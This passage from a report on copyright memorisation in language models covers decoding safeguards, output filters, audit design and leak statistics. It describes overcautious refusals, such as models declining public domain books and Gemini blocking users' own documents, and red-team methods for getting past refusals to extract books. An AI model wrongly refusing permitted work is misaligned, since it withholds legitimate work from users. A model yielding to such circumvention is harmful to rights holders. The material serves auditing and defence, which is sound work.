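How strict a given k is depends on the length of the copied passage. Suppose a safe model has, on average, a one in eight chance of producing each token of a passage it has never seen. Its chance of reproducing ten tokens in a row is then 2⁻³⁰, and its chance of reproducing 50 is 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The table shows the highest chance of copying that each k allows.

| k | A line of 10 tokens | A passage of 50 tokens |
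|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in a billion | 2⁻¹⁵⁰ |
| 10 | about 1 in a million | 2⁻¹⁴⁰ |
| 20 | about 1 in 1,000 | 2⁻¹³⁰ |
| 30 | no limit | 2⁻¹²⁰ |
| 150 | no limit | no limit |

With k = 20, the model is extremely unlikely to recite the 50-token passage but could still occasionally produce a song's hook. This fits a rule that allows short quotations reasonably well, although the formula doesn't account for whether the model names the author or why the user wants the line.

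The bound also allows a model to repeat text that the user supplies. If a user pastes in a poem and asks for it back, the safe model would repeat it too, so the real model can do the same without exceeding the bound. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting a text into a word processor.

Vyas and colleagues divide the training data into two halves so that each protected work appears in only one, and train a model on each half. They use two models because training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive. The combined model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1. In their example, each model recites a different memorised work half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. The combined model never recites either work, because the model that was not trained on that work gives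 it a probability of zero.

Another version of the method draws an output from a model trained on all the data. It compares the probability of that output under this model with its probability under the safe models, and draws again if the ratio is too high. If the full model is almost certain to recite a text, the method may have to draw many times.

Both versions depend on dividing the data so that no text appears in both halves. If even one copy of a popular lyric is in the wrong half, neither model is safe for that song.

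### Anchored Decoding

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses a small safe model, trained only on public domain and openly licensed text, to limit a larger "risky" model trained on ordinary web data. This avoids dividing the data. In the main test, the risky model was Llama 3.1 70B and the safe one was TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion weights that the researchers trained for the purpose.

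The method gives each reply a budget for departing from the safe model. The budget is a fixed allowance k for each token, multiplied by the longest permitted length, which was 200 tokens in the experiments. Decoding then works as follows:

1. Before the reply starts, software compares how the two models predict the words of the user's request. It averages the five largest differences in favour of the risky model and subtracts this "prefix debt" from the budget. The opening of a famous novel produces a large debt.
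2. For each new token, both models give their probabilities.
3. The software calculates how much budget is available so far, less the debt and what earlier tokens have used.
4. It mixes the two sets of probabilities, staying as close to the risky model as the budget allows.
5. It picks a token from the mixture and records how far the mixture departed from the safe model.

The mixture is a weighted geometric mean:

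mixture ∝ safe^w × risky^(1−w)

where w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the token comes from the risky model alone, and as w approaches 1 the choice depends almost entirely on the safe model.

Suppose the allowance is 1 per token and the prefix debt is 4. The available budget is zero for the first four tokens, so they come from the safe model alone. The fifth token has a budget of 5 − 4 = 1. If it uses only 0.2, the sixth has 6 − 4 − 0.2 = 1.8. Ordinary sentences, for which the models usually make similar predictions, use little of the budget and leave more of it for a name or fact that only the larger model can supply. The early restriction is useful because He and colleagues found that copying usually started near the beginning of a reply.

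They tested the method on passages from 16 copyrighted novels, using six measures of copying, and on requests for short biographies. The table compares settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the risky and safe models. Factuality is the share of claims in the biographies that web searches supported. Another model scored fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | Factuality | Fluency | Time per token compared with the risky model |
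|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 | not reported |
| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.18 | 1.0× |
| R-CAD | 0.37 | 3.38 | 2.0× |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 | 1.3× |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 | 1.3× |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 | 1.1× |

CP-Fuse balances the predictions of two models, and TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words from the smaller one. CP-Fuse was designed for two equally capable models trained on separate data, so this test puts it at a disadvantage. An instruction in the system prompt hardly reduced copying and didn't qualify for the table.

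Anchored Decoding gave the best results for all six pairs of models in the study. A version that works on bytes instead of tokens can pair models with different tokenizers. The method needs no retraining or list of protected works, but it requires access to the risky model's probabilities, which rules out most models available only through a company's service. The experiments used models without post-training, so they don't show how well the method works in a chatbot that already refuses most requests for lyrics.

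He and colleagues prove that the total departure from the safe model stays within the budget. In the main version, however, the budget limits an average over possible outputs, which is weaker than the strict form of near access-freeness. Suppose the safe model gives a 200-token passage a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, and the budget is 1 bit per token, or 200 bits in total. A model that recited the passage a third of the time and otherwise behaved like the safe model would use about 600 ÷ 3 = 200 bits, so it would stay within the budget. The measured reduction in copying is therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is. A stricter version limits the worst case, and its output is somewhat more fluent but less factual.

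These guarantees also depend on the safe model being free of protected text. An openly licensed website can contain a lyric that the site's owner had no right to publish.

### Whether the bound prevents copying

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can meet the definition of near access-freeness and still let a user recover its training data word for word. One reason is that the limit applies to each request separately, so if every reply may reveal k bits about a text, many replies together can reveal all of it. For any chosen k, Cohen constructed a model whose output distribution differs from random coin flips by at most k bits, yet a user with enough replies can reconstruct the whole training set.

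Cohen's other proof concerns the method that combines two halves of the data, where k isn't fixed and can be much larger for some requests. Suppose a request describes the ideas in a children's book without using any of its words. The model trained on the book always recites it, while the other model gives that exact text a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The lower of the two probabilities is 2⁻¹⁵⁰ for the book and zero for every other text, so after rescaling, the combined model always recites the book. The bound still holds, but k is 150 for this request, which allows the book to have a probability of 1.

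Cohen built these models for his proofs about the definition, and the proofs don't show that ordinary training produces similar ones. He accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in practice. Vyas and colleagues also said from the start that their work can't rule out infringement in every setting. Anchored Decoding avoids the problem with combined halves, because its budget is the same for every request and its safe model shouldn't have been trained on any protected work. The objection about repeated requests still applies, since each reply gets a new budget.

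A court could also find that a reply infringes copyright no matter how close the model is to a safe one. Cohen cites the view of Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that a defendant can't escape liability by arguing that it would have copied the same work from somewhere else. Vyas and colleagues think their test is stronger than the legal one but leave open whether courts will accept it.

As an alternative, Cohen proposes a guarantee that covers a user's whole interaction with the model, including repeated requests. If the same user would have at most a β chance of copying a work with a model trained without it, the chance of copying it with the real model must be at most κ. The guarantee would protect someone who asks for a song by title and knows none of the words, because a model that had never seen the song couldn't supply them.

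Cohen shows that differentially private training provides this guarantee if each protected work, including anything derived from it, appears in only one item of the training data. The bound is roughly

κ = e^ε × β × N

where N is the number of protected works that the data gives access to. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, κ is about 30 million times β. A user would have to be extremely unlikely to copy anything by accident for the result to mean much, and Cohen describes it as mostly of theoretical interest. The need to remove duplicates is just as hard to meet here as in the earlier method.

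### GitHub Copilot's check for matching code

Commercial products mostly use simpler checks. In June 2022 GitHub gave Copilot users the option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). The company acknowledged that blocking doesn't suit every use and later added an option to show the match and its source.

Copilot compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on GitHub. GitHub reports that fewer than 1% of suggestions typically match.

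If the user has chosen to block matches, Copilot discards the suggestion without showing it. Otherwise, the user can accept the code and find its source in a log, with a link to each matching file and the name of any licence. In its chat window, Copilot displays a notice below the answer that similar code exists, with a link to the details. According to GitHub, some of its products don't support blocking and always show references instead.

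Copilot's check misses code in private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub. GitHub updates the index only every few months, so the check also misses recent code and can link to files that no longer exist. If a user edits a suggestion after accepting it, Copilot doesn't check the new version.

A match doesn't prove that Copilot copied anything protected. GitHub suggests testing the feature by asking for FizzBuzz, a short programming exercise that thousands of people have solved in nearly the same way. Blocking matches removes the standard solution along with any real copy. Showing the source instead lets the user decide whether the match matters, and this works well for code because many licences allow copying with attribution.

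### Gemini's stop for recitation

Google's Gemini models can stop in the middle of an answer and return the code RECITATION to the software that made the request. The *Troubleshooting guide* says this means the output may resemble certain data, and advises developers to make the request and its context more distinctive. The guide doesn't specify the data or how close the resemblance has to be.

What the user sees depends on the application. In *finishReason*, a June 2026 post on Google's developer forum, Daniel described a legal assistant that summarises contracts, leases and court reports uploaded by its users. Gemini kept stopping partway through, and users saw an incomplete answer and a general error message. In one case, it stopped after 347 tokens of output on a request of more than 255,000 tokens. The response to the application included a message that the text might resemble existing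 copyrighted works, but it lacked a field that the software expected, so the software reported a different error.

Other developers have had the same problem with their own material. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas was using Gemini to translate text from a website he ran. Every source Gemini listed for the supposed recitation was a page on that site. A forum reply said the check could not be switched off and suggested making the model's choice of words more random. That may help a translation get through, but it would be a bad way to copy a contract, which must be exact. In *Encountering the finishReason*, a developer wanted only to extract the text from documents the company had the rights to, so any change in wording would have been an error.

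These individual complaints are examples of a check treating text the user supplied as if the model had recalled it. They don't show how often Gemini makes this mistake. Google could reduce the problem by comparing the output with the user's documents before stopping it.

### Anthropic's intellectual property reminder

A company can send the model a warning instead of blocking its reply, and leave the response to the model. The September prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 lists six reminders or warnings that Anthropic may send when a classifier detects something or another condition is met. One is called "ip_reminder", presumably for intellectual property.

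It is unclear from the prompt whether users see this reminder. If they don't, they see only Claude's reply, which might be a refusal, a summary or an ordinary answer. Anthropic has not published the reminder's wording in the prompt, what triggers it or how often it is wrong.

A reminder handles exceptions better than a filter, because the model can still consider the whole conversation. If the classifier flags a Keats ode, Claude can recognise the poem and recite it anyway. But the model may ignore the reminder, or recite from memory before noticing the problem. A reminder can also make an overcautious model refuse a request it would otherwise have answered correctly.

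Anthropic tells Claude that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions. This protects against users who fake a message from Anthropic permitting Claude to recite a song. It also prevents Anthropic from using a reminder to tell Claude that a work is licensed, so Claude has to get that information from another source, such as the system prompt.

### Making a filter follow the quotation rule

A filter needs the same limits and exceptions as the rule it enforces, or it will block replies the model was right to give. At about six characters per word, including the space, a 15-word limit is roughly 90 characters. A filter set at 50 characters would block many permitted quotations, while one set at 150, like Copilot's, would let through about 25 words. Counting words is more accurate than counting characters.

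To limit how much of a work a user receives over a whole conversation, the filter has to record which parts the user has already received. A Bloom filter can't do this alone, because it shows only whether a run of words is in the index, not which work it comes from. The company needs a second index that identifies the work, but it only has to search that index when the Bloom filter finds a match.

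The index should leave out public domain and licensed works. Since copyright status varies by country, a company may need several indexes. Common legal phrases, standard licences and long names also need exemptions.

Many chatbots display a reply word by word as the model writes it, so a filter that waits for the end may remove a verse that the user has already read. The system can avoid this by holding back a sentence or two while the filter checks them, which causes a short delay. If the filter finds a quotation that is too long, it can send the draft back to the model with an instruction to shorten the quotation and offer a summary, which is more useful than an error message. If the draft contains hazardous instructions, the system should discard it instead of rewording it.

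## Auditing for leaks with reworded requests

An audit looks for leaks by testing the finished product with every safeguard in place. Testing them together is necessary because training, the system prompt and the output filter can each pass their own tests and still fail when combined. For example, a filter may not recognise a lyric that the model has translated. The auditor needs the company's written rule before starting, because a 20-word quotation that one company allows may be a leak under another's limit.

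### Choosing the works

Famous works are the most likely to leak, so the auditor should pick one group of works by hand: hit songs, bestselling novels, much-quoted articles and any work that has caused a complaint. Results for these works show how bad a leak can get but not how common leaks are, so the auditor estimates that from a second group, drawn at random from a defined list such as every song a publisher owns.

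The auditor also records each work's legal status. Reciting a public domain poem isn't a leak, so such poems belong in a separate test for wrongful refusals. The protected works should include some modern translations of old books and some works published just after the public domain cut-off.

The audit also needs a few control works that the model can't have memorised. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, used a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. None of the models could continue it. Any match with a control work comes from chance, a web search or the auditor's own request, and words from the request should never count as leaked.

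### Writing the requests

For each work, the auditor writes a family of requests for the same amount of the same text. The table lists five kinds.

| Kind of request | How it asks for the text | What a leak suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Names the work and asks for its words | The safeguards fail in the plainest case |
| Indirect | Describes the work without naming it | The model relies on recognising titles |
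| Translated | Uses another language for the request or the answer | The safeguards work mainly in English |
| In pieces | Asks for a little at a time in one conversation | The system doesn't add up quotations |
| Embedded | Makes the text part of a larger task, such as a worksheet | The model judges the task and overlooks the text inside it |

Each kind needs at least two wordings, since a single sentence may succeed or fail because of one odd word. Tone can matter too. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) describes a benchmark that words every task in four ways: neutrally, with a reminder to respect copyright, in a hurry, and in a hurry with a remark that licences don't matter. The benchmark tests AI agents that choose images for websites, merchandise and presentations, but its design would also suit text. Because the task stays the same, a difference in results is probably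 due to the tone.

The auditor should use wordings that the model didn't see in training, as in the developer's own tests. An auditor who plans to repeat the audit should also keep some requests private, so that the developer can't fix the model's responses to those requests alone.

### Asking more than once

A model that picks its words partly at random can refuse a request four times and answer it on the fifth. If a request leaks with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one leak in k independent answers is

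1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each answer has a 2% chance of leaking the text, five answers reveal the leak about 10% of the time, and 100 answers about 87% of the time. Liu and colleagues took 100 answers for each book passage in their fine-tuning experiments. Doing that for a whole audit would take a lot of compute, so an auditor could take five answers to every request and 100 to those that come close to leaking. The extra answers need their own column in the results, because adding them to the average would give the worst requests too much weight.

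Auditors should also spread repeats over several days, because Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later answered the identical one. When an auditor asks for a text in pieces, the whole conversation counts as one trial.

An auditor can score each answer separately to measure how much one reply reveals, or score all the answers together to measure how much a patient user could collect. Liu and colleagues scored them together, calculating the share of a book's words that appeared in at least one recovered passage.

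### Scoring the answers

Software can compare each answer with the original, but different scores detect different kinds of copying. Suppose this invented text of 24 words is the protected work:

> The ferry left at dawn with nobody aboard. Marta watched it from the pier and counted the lamps until the fog hid them.

Four replies show how the scores differ:

- the first changes "pier" to "quay" and nothing else;
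- the second gives both sentences word for word but in the opposite order;
- the third is a paraphrase: "At dawn the empty ferry sailed. From the pier Marta counted its lamps until fog hid them.";
- the fourth contains an exact copy inside a reply of 240 words.

The simplest score is the longest common substring, which is the longest unbroken run of words that the two texts share. ROUGE-L, a score that researchers developed for evaluating summaries, uses the longest common subsequence instead. The words must be in the same order, but other words may come between them. Dividing the length of this subsequence by the length of the original gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the reply gives precision. Many programs report a combination of the two:

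F = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

Ahmed and colleagues designed near-verbatim recall for whole books. It ignores scattered words and counts only long passages that match almost exactly:

1. Software finds the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then searches the text on either side of it for more.
2. It joins neighbouring runs if the gap between them is at most two words in both texts and the two gaps differ by at most one word. It then discards anything shorter than 20 words.
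3. It joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words that differ by at most three, and discards anything shorter than 100 words.
4. It adds up the matching words, leaving out those in the gaps, and divides by the length of the book.

A 24-word text can't reach 100 words, so the last column of the table stops after the second step.

| Reply | Longest common substring | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F | Near-verbatim recall, 20-word minimum |
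|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word changed | 13 words | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Sentences swapped | 16 words | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 3 words | 42% | 49% | 0% |
| Exact copy in a long reply | 24 words | 100% | 18% | 100% |

One changed word nearly halves the longest common substring, although a reader would hardly notice the change. ROUGE-L handles that case well, but its F score drops when a copy sits inside a long reply. Extra length doesn't lower recall, but a long unrelated reply can match many common words such as "the" and "and". Near-verbatim recall avoids these accidental matches but misses the swapped sentences completely, because neither sentence reaches 20 words and the method requires passages to be in their original order.

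The thresholds also depend on the purpose of the test. Before trying to recover a whole book, Ahmed and colleagues required one unbroken run covering at least 60% of a short target passage. They chose the 100-word minimum because they wanted proof that a model had memorised a book, and accepted that they would miss shorter copies. An audit of a 15-word quotation limit needs a much lower threshold, because a 100-word minimum would miss a complete chorus. It should flag any unbroken run of more than 15 words and add up the shorter runs from the same work.

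Using two scores together helps. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* publishers did this when matching their articles to copies held by OpenAI and Microsoft. They required 80% of an article's three-word sequences to appear in the copy, to measure how much of the article was there, and one shared run of 16 words, to make coincidence unlikely.

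None of these scores works across languages. A French translation of an English lyric would score close to zero, even though it could infringe copyright. The auditor can compare the reply with a published translation, or translate the reply back into English and ask someone who reads both languages to check. Ahmed and colleagues also noticed that text their method did not count as copied often repeated a book's characters, themes and events.

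A person should read the matches before anyone reports them, because a raw count can greatly overstate the problem. *Mimir* (2026), a paper on a small model trained on permissively licensed data, describes an audit that gave the model 64 tokens from a source and checked whether it produced the next 64 exactly. The audit found 5,562 exact matches in 136.6 million checks. After another model and then a human reviewer examined them, only 62, about one in ninety, were found to be coherent or expressive prose.

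The audit can only show whether an answer broke the rule, so even a confirmed match doesn't establish that the company broke the law. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that benchmark results should guide fixes rather than decide liability, which also depends on matters such as fair use that no score measures.

Similarity scores don't suit private or hazardous text, so the auditor should list the sensitive details in advance and check each answer for them. A qualified person has to judge whether a hazardous answer contains usable instructions, and the audit report shouldn't reproduce them.

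### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the auditor finds no leak in n independent trials. The highest leak rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials, the limit is about 1%. With 3,000 trials, it is about 0.1%.

This works only if the trials are independent, and rewordings of one request aren't. If a model has never memorised a song, all 30 requests for it will come back clean, and the last 29 add very little information about other songs. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 requests for each of ten songs. In the worst case, the auditor has really made ten observations, and the limit on the share of songs that leak is

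1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Statisticians often correct for this with a design effect. For m requests per work and a correlation of ρ between the results for the same work, the effective number of trials is

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 19, and the limit is roughly 14%. But a test with no leaks provides no way to estimate ρ, so it is safer to count works. To show that fewer than 1% of songs leak under these requests, the auditor needs about 300 songs drawn at random. With five kinds of request, two wordings of each and five answers to each wording, that comes to

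300 × 5 × 2 × 5 = 15,000 answers

The limit applies only to the list the songs came from and the kinds of request tested. A clean result on 300 random songs doesn't cover a wording nobody tried, and the 40 famous songs the auditor picked by hand can't be added to the 300.

The average leak rate can hide which works leak. Suppose an audit takes 50 answers for each of 100 works, and two works leak in half of their answers. The average leak rate is then 50 in 5,000, or 1%. If every work leaked in 1% of its answers, the average would be the same, but about 40 works would show at least one leak. The first result calls for an urgent fix for two works, while the second suggests a general weakness.

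An audit report should therefore give the average leak rate, the number of works that leaked at least once, and the worst result for each work, including the length of the longest leak. In the first case above, two works out of 100 leaked, which is consistent with a true share between about 0.2% and 7%. The worst result tends to be more severe when there are more attempts, so a comparison between two models is fair only if both received the same requests the same number of times.

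### Thirteen books and four commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025 to see whether they could still extract long passages from commercial systems despite their refusals and filters. The open-weight models in the earlier book study lacked these safeguards.

The researchers tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States. They chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. For each book, they supplied a short opening, asked the model to continue it, and kept asking for more if the first answer was close enough to the original. They then calculated near-verbatim recall with the full 100-word minimum. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

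| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of the continuation run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the book when simply asked, though Gemini's check for recitation cut off some early runs until the researchers changed their settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but the researchers overcame the refusals. GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter.

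Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less. The exceptions included three more books that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost completely: *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The last two are in the public domain in the United States. No model got past the first step with *The Duchess War*, a romance by Courtney Milan.

A small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced was about 3,700. Either would exceed any reasonable quotation limit, so an audit should report the number of words as well as the percentage.

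The study doesn't rank the four models. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model to recover as much text as possible, and most results come from a single run. They recovered more from GPT-4.1 in a more intensive attempt, so the original figures are minimum estimates. Because the books weren't a random sample, the results show how bad a leak could be but not how many books would leak.

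Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the problem in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, their method still worked on some of the systems. All four models are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on newer ones, so it isn't known whether current models would recite less.

### Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations

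The copyright cases against OpenAI have produced a very different set of numbers, because the company had to give the plaintiffs a sample of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert searched 20 million of them for the news publishers' articles and found 24 word-for-word copies:

24 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.00012%

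The publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%, by OpenAI's account. The longest copies in these searches had 29 and 43 words.

In a second brief of the same title and date, covering the authors' cases, OpenAI reports 14 exact or near-exact copies from 212 books in the same conversations. Twelve of them had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. OpenAI calculates a rate of 0.00007% by dividing 14 by 20 million conversations. Those conversations contained 95 million outputs, so the rate per output would be almost five times lower. Such rates are comparable only if their denominators count the same thing.

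Both sides also ran deliberate tests, which the table lists alongside the search of real conversations. All the figures, including those for the plaintiffs' tests, come from OpenAI's briefs.

| Evidence | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, news articles | 20 million conversations | 24 copies |
| Real conversations, books | The same 20 million | 14 copies |
| OpenAI's prompts about random articles | 710 works, over 68,000 outputs | No copies |
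| OpenAI's attempt to force copying of articles | 19 works, over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Publishers' attempt to force copying | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of their works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |
| Authors' attempt to force copying | Over 5.3 million prompts | Longest copy 1,899 words, from *A Game of Thrones* |

The third row shows why it matters to count by work. If all 68,000 outputs were independent, a clean result would put the leak rate below about 0.004%. Counting the 710 works instead raises that limit to about 0.4%. The test is reassuring about a typical article, but the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, and a leak rate of 0.4% would mean that more than 40,000 of them could leak.

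The publishers' test found some of those exceptions. OpenAI presents fewer than 2.6% of works as a small share. That is small for an ordinary reader, but the *New York Times* alone is suing over about six million articles, and 2% of those would be 120,000. The publishers' experts also used models and settings that weren't available in ChatGPT, so their figure is a better measure of what the models had memorised than of what a ChatGPT user could obtain.

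In the authors' test, nearly all the prompts supplied passages from the books and asked the models to continue them. Ahmed and colleagues had recovered nothing from *A Game of Thrones* with GPT-4.1, but the authors' expert tested earlier OpenAI models, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

The rate in real conversations is the product of two others:

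rate in the logs = share of conversations that ask for the text × chance of a leak when they do

Most people use ChatGPT for other things, so very few conversations ask for the text of the publishers' articles. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 does. A rate of 0.00012% in the logs would then mean that 12% of those requests succeed. If one conversation in 100 asked, the same rate would mean that about 0.01% succeed. An auditor can't tell from the logs alone whether a model rarely leaks or leaks often but is rarely asked.

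In a deliberate test, the testers ask for copied text every time, which removes the effect of how often ordinary users ask for it. The result still depends on which works the testers chose and how hard they tried, and it can't show how often the public receives copied text.

The logs are therefore the better evidence of how much copied text users have received. A test with plain requests shows what the next person who asks for a song is likely to get, and it most closely matches the Munich court's approach. A test that tries to defeat the safeguards shows what a determined user could get. A company needs all three, and it shouldn't use a low rate of copying in the logs to excuse a failure in the plain test.

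Even if copies appear very rarely in the logs, a large service can produce many of them. At a rate of 0.00012%, a service with a billion conversations a day would produce 1,200 copies a day. The searches also covered only the works in the lawsuits, so they would have missed all song lyrics and the text of every other newspaper.

If the 20 million conversations were a random sample, chance alone could plausibly produce any count between about 15 and 36, so the sample is large enough. How OpenAI assembled the sample raises more serious doubts. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, it covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and business accounts. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and replaced more than 1.7 million of those selected for the sample. They say the replacements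 left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. The motion was still pending in September 2026, when OpenAI filed its briefs.

The date of a conversation matters too, because safeguards change. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation. A leak rate that combines conversations from before and after such a change is a poor estimate for either period.

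### What outside auditors can't see

An outsider who tests a commercial model usually doesn't know what it was trained on. If the model fails to recite a novel, the book may not have been in its training data, the model may have trained on it without memorising it, or it may have memorised the text and refused to recite it. New wording or further fine-tuning could release the text only in the last case. The *Mimir* audit could check the model against its known sources, but an outsider can't do this with a closed model. Even with a court order, the news publishers had to search OpenAI's training data on laptops in a single room in San Francisco.

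A successful extraction is easier to interpret than a failed one. If web search was off, a long, near-exact passage that the auditor did not supply is strong evidence that the model memorised it. If the product normally has search, the auditor should test it with search on and off, since copying a fetched article can also break the rule.

An outside auditor who sees a reply stop can't tell whether the model or an output filter stopped it. OpenAI says in its brief in the authors' cases that it screens outputs with a Bloom filter as the model writes them. The filter can't hold all the training data, so OpenAI filled it with the sequences that were easiest to regurgitate in its own tests. The famous passages that auditors are likely to try are also the ones most likely to be in the filter, so a good result on them may not extend to less familiar works. The developer can run the same requests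 with the filter on and off, and should publish both results if it wants outsiders to trust the model as well as the product.

Because safeguards differ between products, the auditor should test each product that matters and name it in the results.

Companies also change their models and filters without announcing it. Ahmed and colleagues limited their experiments to about a month for this reason. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat app. An audit should record the date, the product, the exact model version and every setting the auditor could control. Running a small, fixed set of requests every week would show when the behaviour changes, though not why. If the results change, the auditor has to repeat the full audit, because the earlier one tested a system that users no longer have.

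## Measuring the requests that are wrongly refused

An audit that counts only leaks gives its best score to a model that refuses everything, even though that model wrongly refuses to reproduce a Keats ode, the MIT License and the user's own essay. A model that has memorised nothing gets the same score, even if it has no safeguards.

A useful audit therefore also measures specificity, which is a model's ability to answer the requests the rule permits while declining the others. This takes two rates:

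leak rate = leaks ÷ requests the model should decline

wrongful refusal rate = wrongful refusals ÷ requests the model should answer

A model that refuses everything has a leak rate of 0% and a wrongful refusal rate of 100%.

### Protected and public domain books in 2024

An auditor can tell careful models from those that can't recite by making the same requests about two similar sets of works, one protected and one in the public domain. Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLMs and Memorization* with 20 popular books of each kind and seven chatbots. They used 1,147 prompts to request as much of the original text as possible.

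The count included only matches of more than 160 characters. This threshold comes from a German law on platforms for user-generated content. Under certain conditions, the law presumes that shorter extracts are lawful. Longer extracts can also be lawful, so the threshold is a convention for measurement. The matching software allowed for single changed words and found 52.5% more matches than an exact search.

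For each model, the researchers divided the amount of protected text by the amount of public domain text:

copyright discrimination ratio = characters recited per protected book ÷ characters recited per public domain book

A lower ratio is better. They also labelled a sample of replies by hand, which gives the refusal rates in the last two columns.

| Model | Characters per protected book | Characters per public domain book | Ratio | Refusals, protected | Refusals, public domain |
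|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 774.5 | 33,034.1 | 0.023 | 73.6% | 19.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.5 | 2,716.0 | 0.023 | 96.0% | 91.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 697.2 | 1,898.7 | 0.367 | 44.1% | 11.5% |
| Alpaca 7B | 3.6 | 158.5 | 0.022 | 0% | 0% |
| OpenGPT-X 7B | 0.3 | 0.0 | none | 4.4% | 4.5% |

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Alpaca have almost the same ratio but behave very differently. GPT-4 recited public domain books at length, GPT-3.5 refused nine in ten requests for them, and Alpaca mostly made up text or answered in its own words. The ratio is therefore useful only alongside the refusal rates. OpenGPT-X leaked the least copyrighted text, but it couldn't recite the public domain books either.

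Some of GPT-4's wrongful refusals contained both a book's correct publication date and the false claim that the book was under copyright. The model had the date it needed but misapplied the copyright rule, an error that better training could correct.

Earlier versions of the two GPT models show that a developer can reduce recitation of protected books without refusing more public domain text. Between the June and November 2023 versions, GPT-3.5's recitation fell by 98% for protected books, but also by 89% for public domain books. GPT-4's recitation fell by 77% for protected books and rose by 42% for public domain books.

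Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SHIELD*, ran a similar comparison with bestselling books, popular song lyrics and well-known poems. They either asked for the text by title or gave the model the first 50 words. The table shows refusal rates averaged over both kinds of request.

| Model | Protected books | Protected lyrics | Public domain books | Public domain poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.0% | 87.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% |
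| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 58.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.0% | 48.0% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 2.5% | 17.0% | 14.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku refused requests for public domain and copyrighted books equally often. In one example, Claude 3 declined to give the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, published in 1859, because it was "copyrighted material". Gemini 1.5 Pro refused public domain books more often than copyrighted ones.

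GPT-3.5 refused 91% of public domain requests in one study and 3.5% in the other. Mueller and colleagues asked for long passages, including whole chapters, while Liu, Sun and colleagues asked for the first 100 words of a book or for one poem. The researchers may also have tested different versions of the model. A wrongful refusal rate therefore applies only to the kind of request the auditor made.

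These models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated either comparison on models from late 2026. Developers' own tests can also miss wrongful refusals. OpenAI's regurgitation tests for o1 counted every refusal as correct, so they would not detect a model that refuses to quote Dickens.

### Repeating Wikipedia

The most detailed recent study is *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, such as abortion, policing and censorship in China. They pasted each page after the words "repeat after me:", so the models didn't need to recall anything, and sent the same requests about every two weeks in the summer of 2025.

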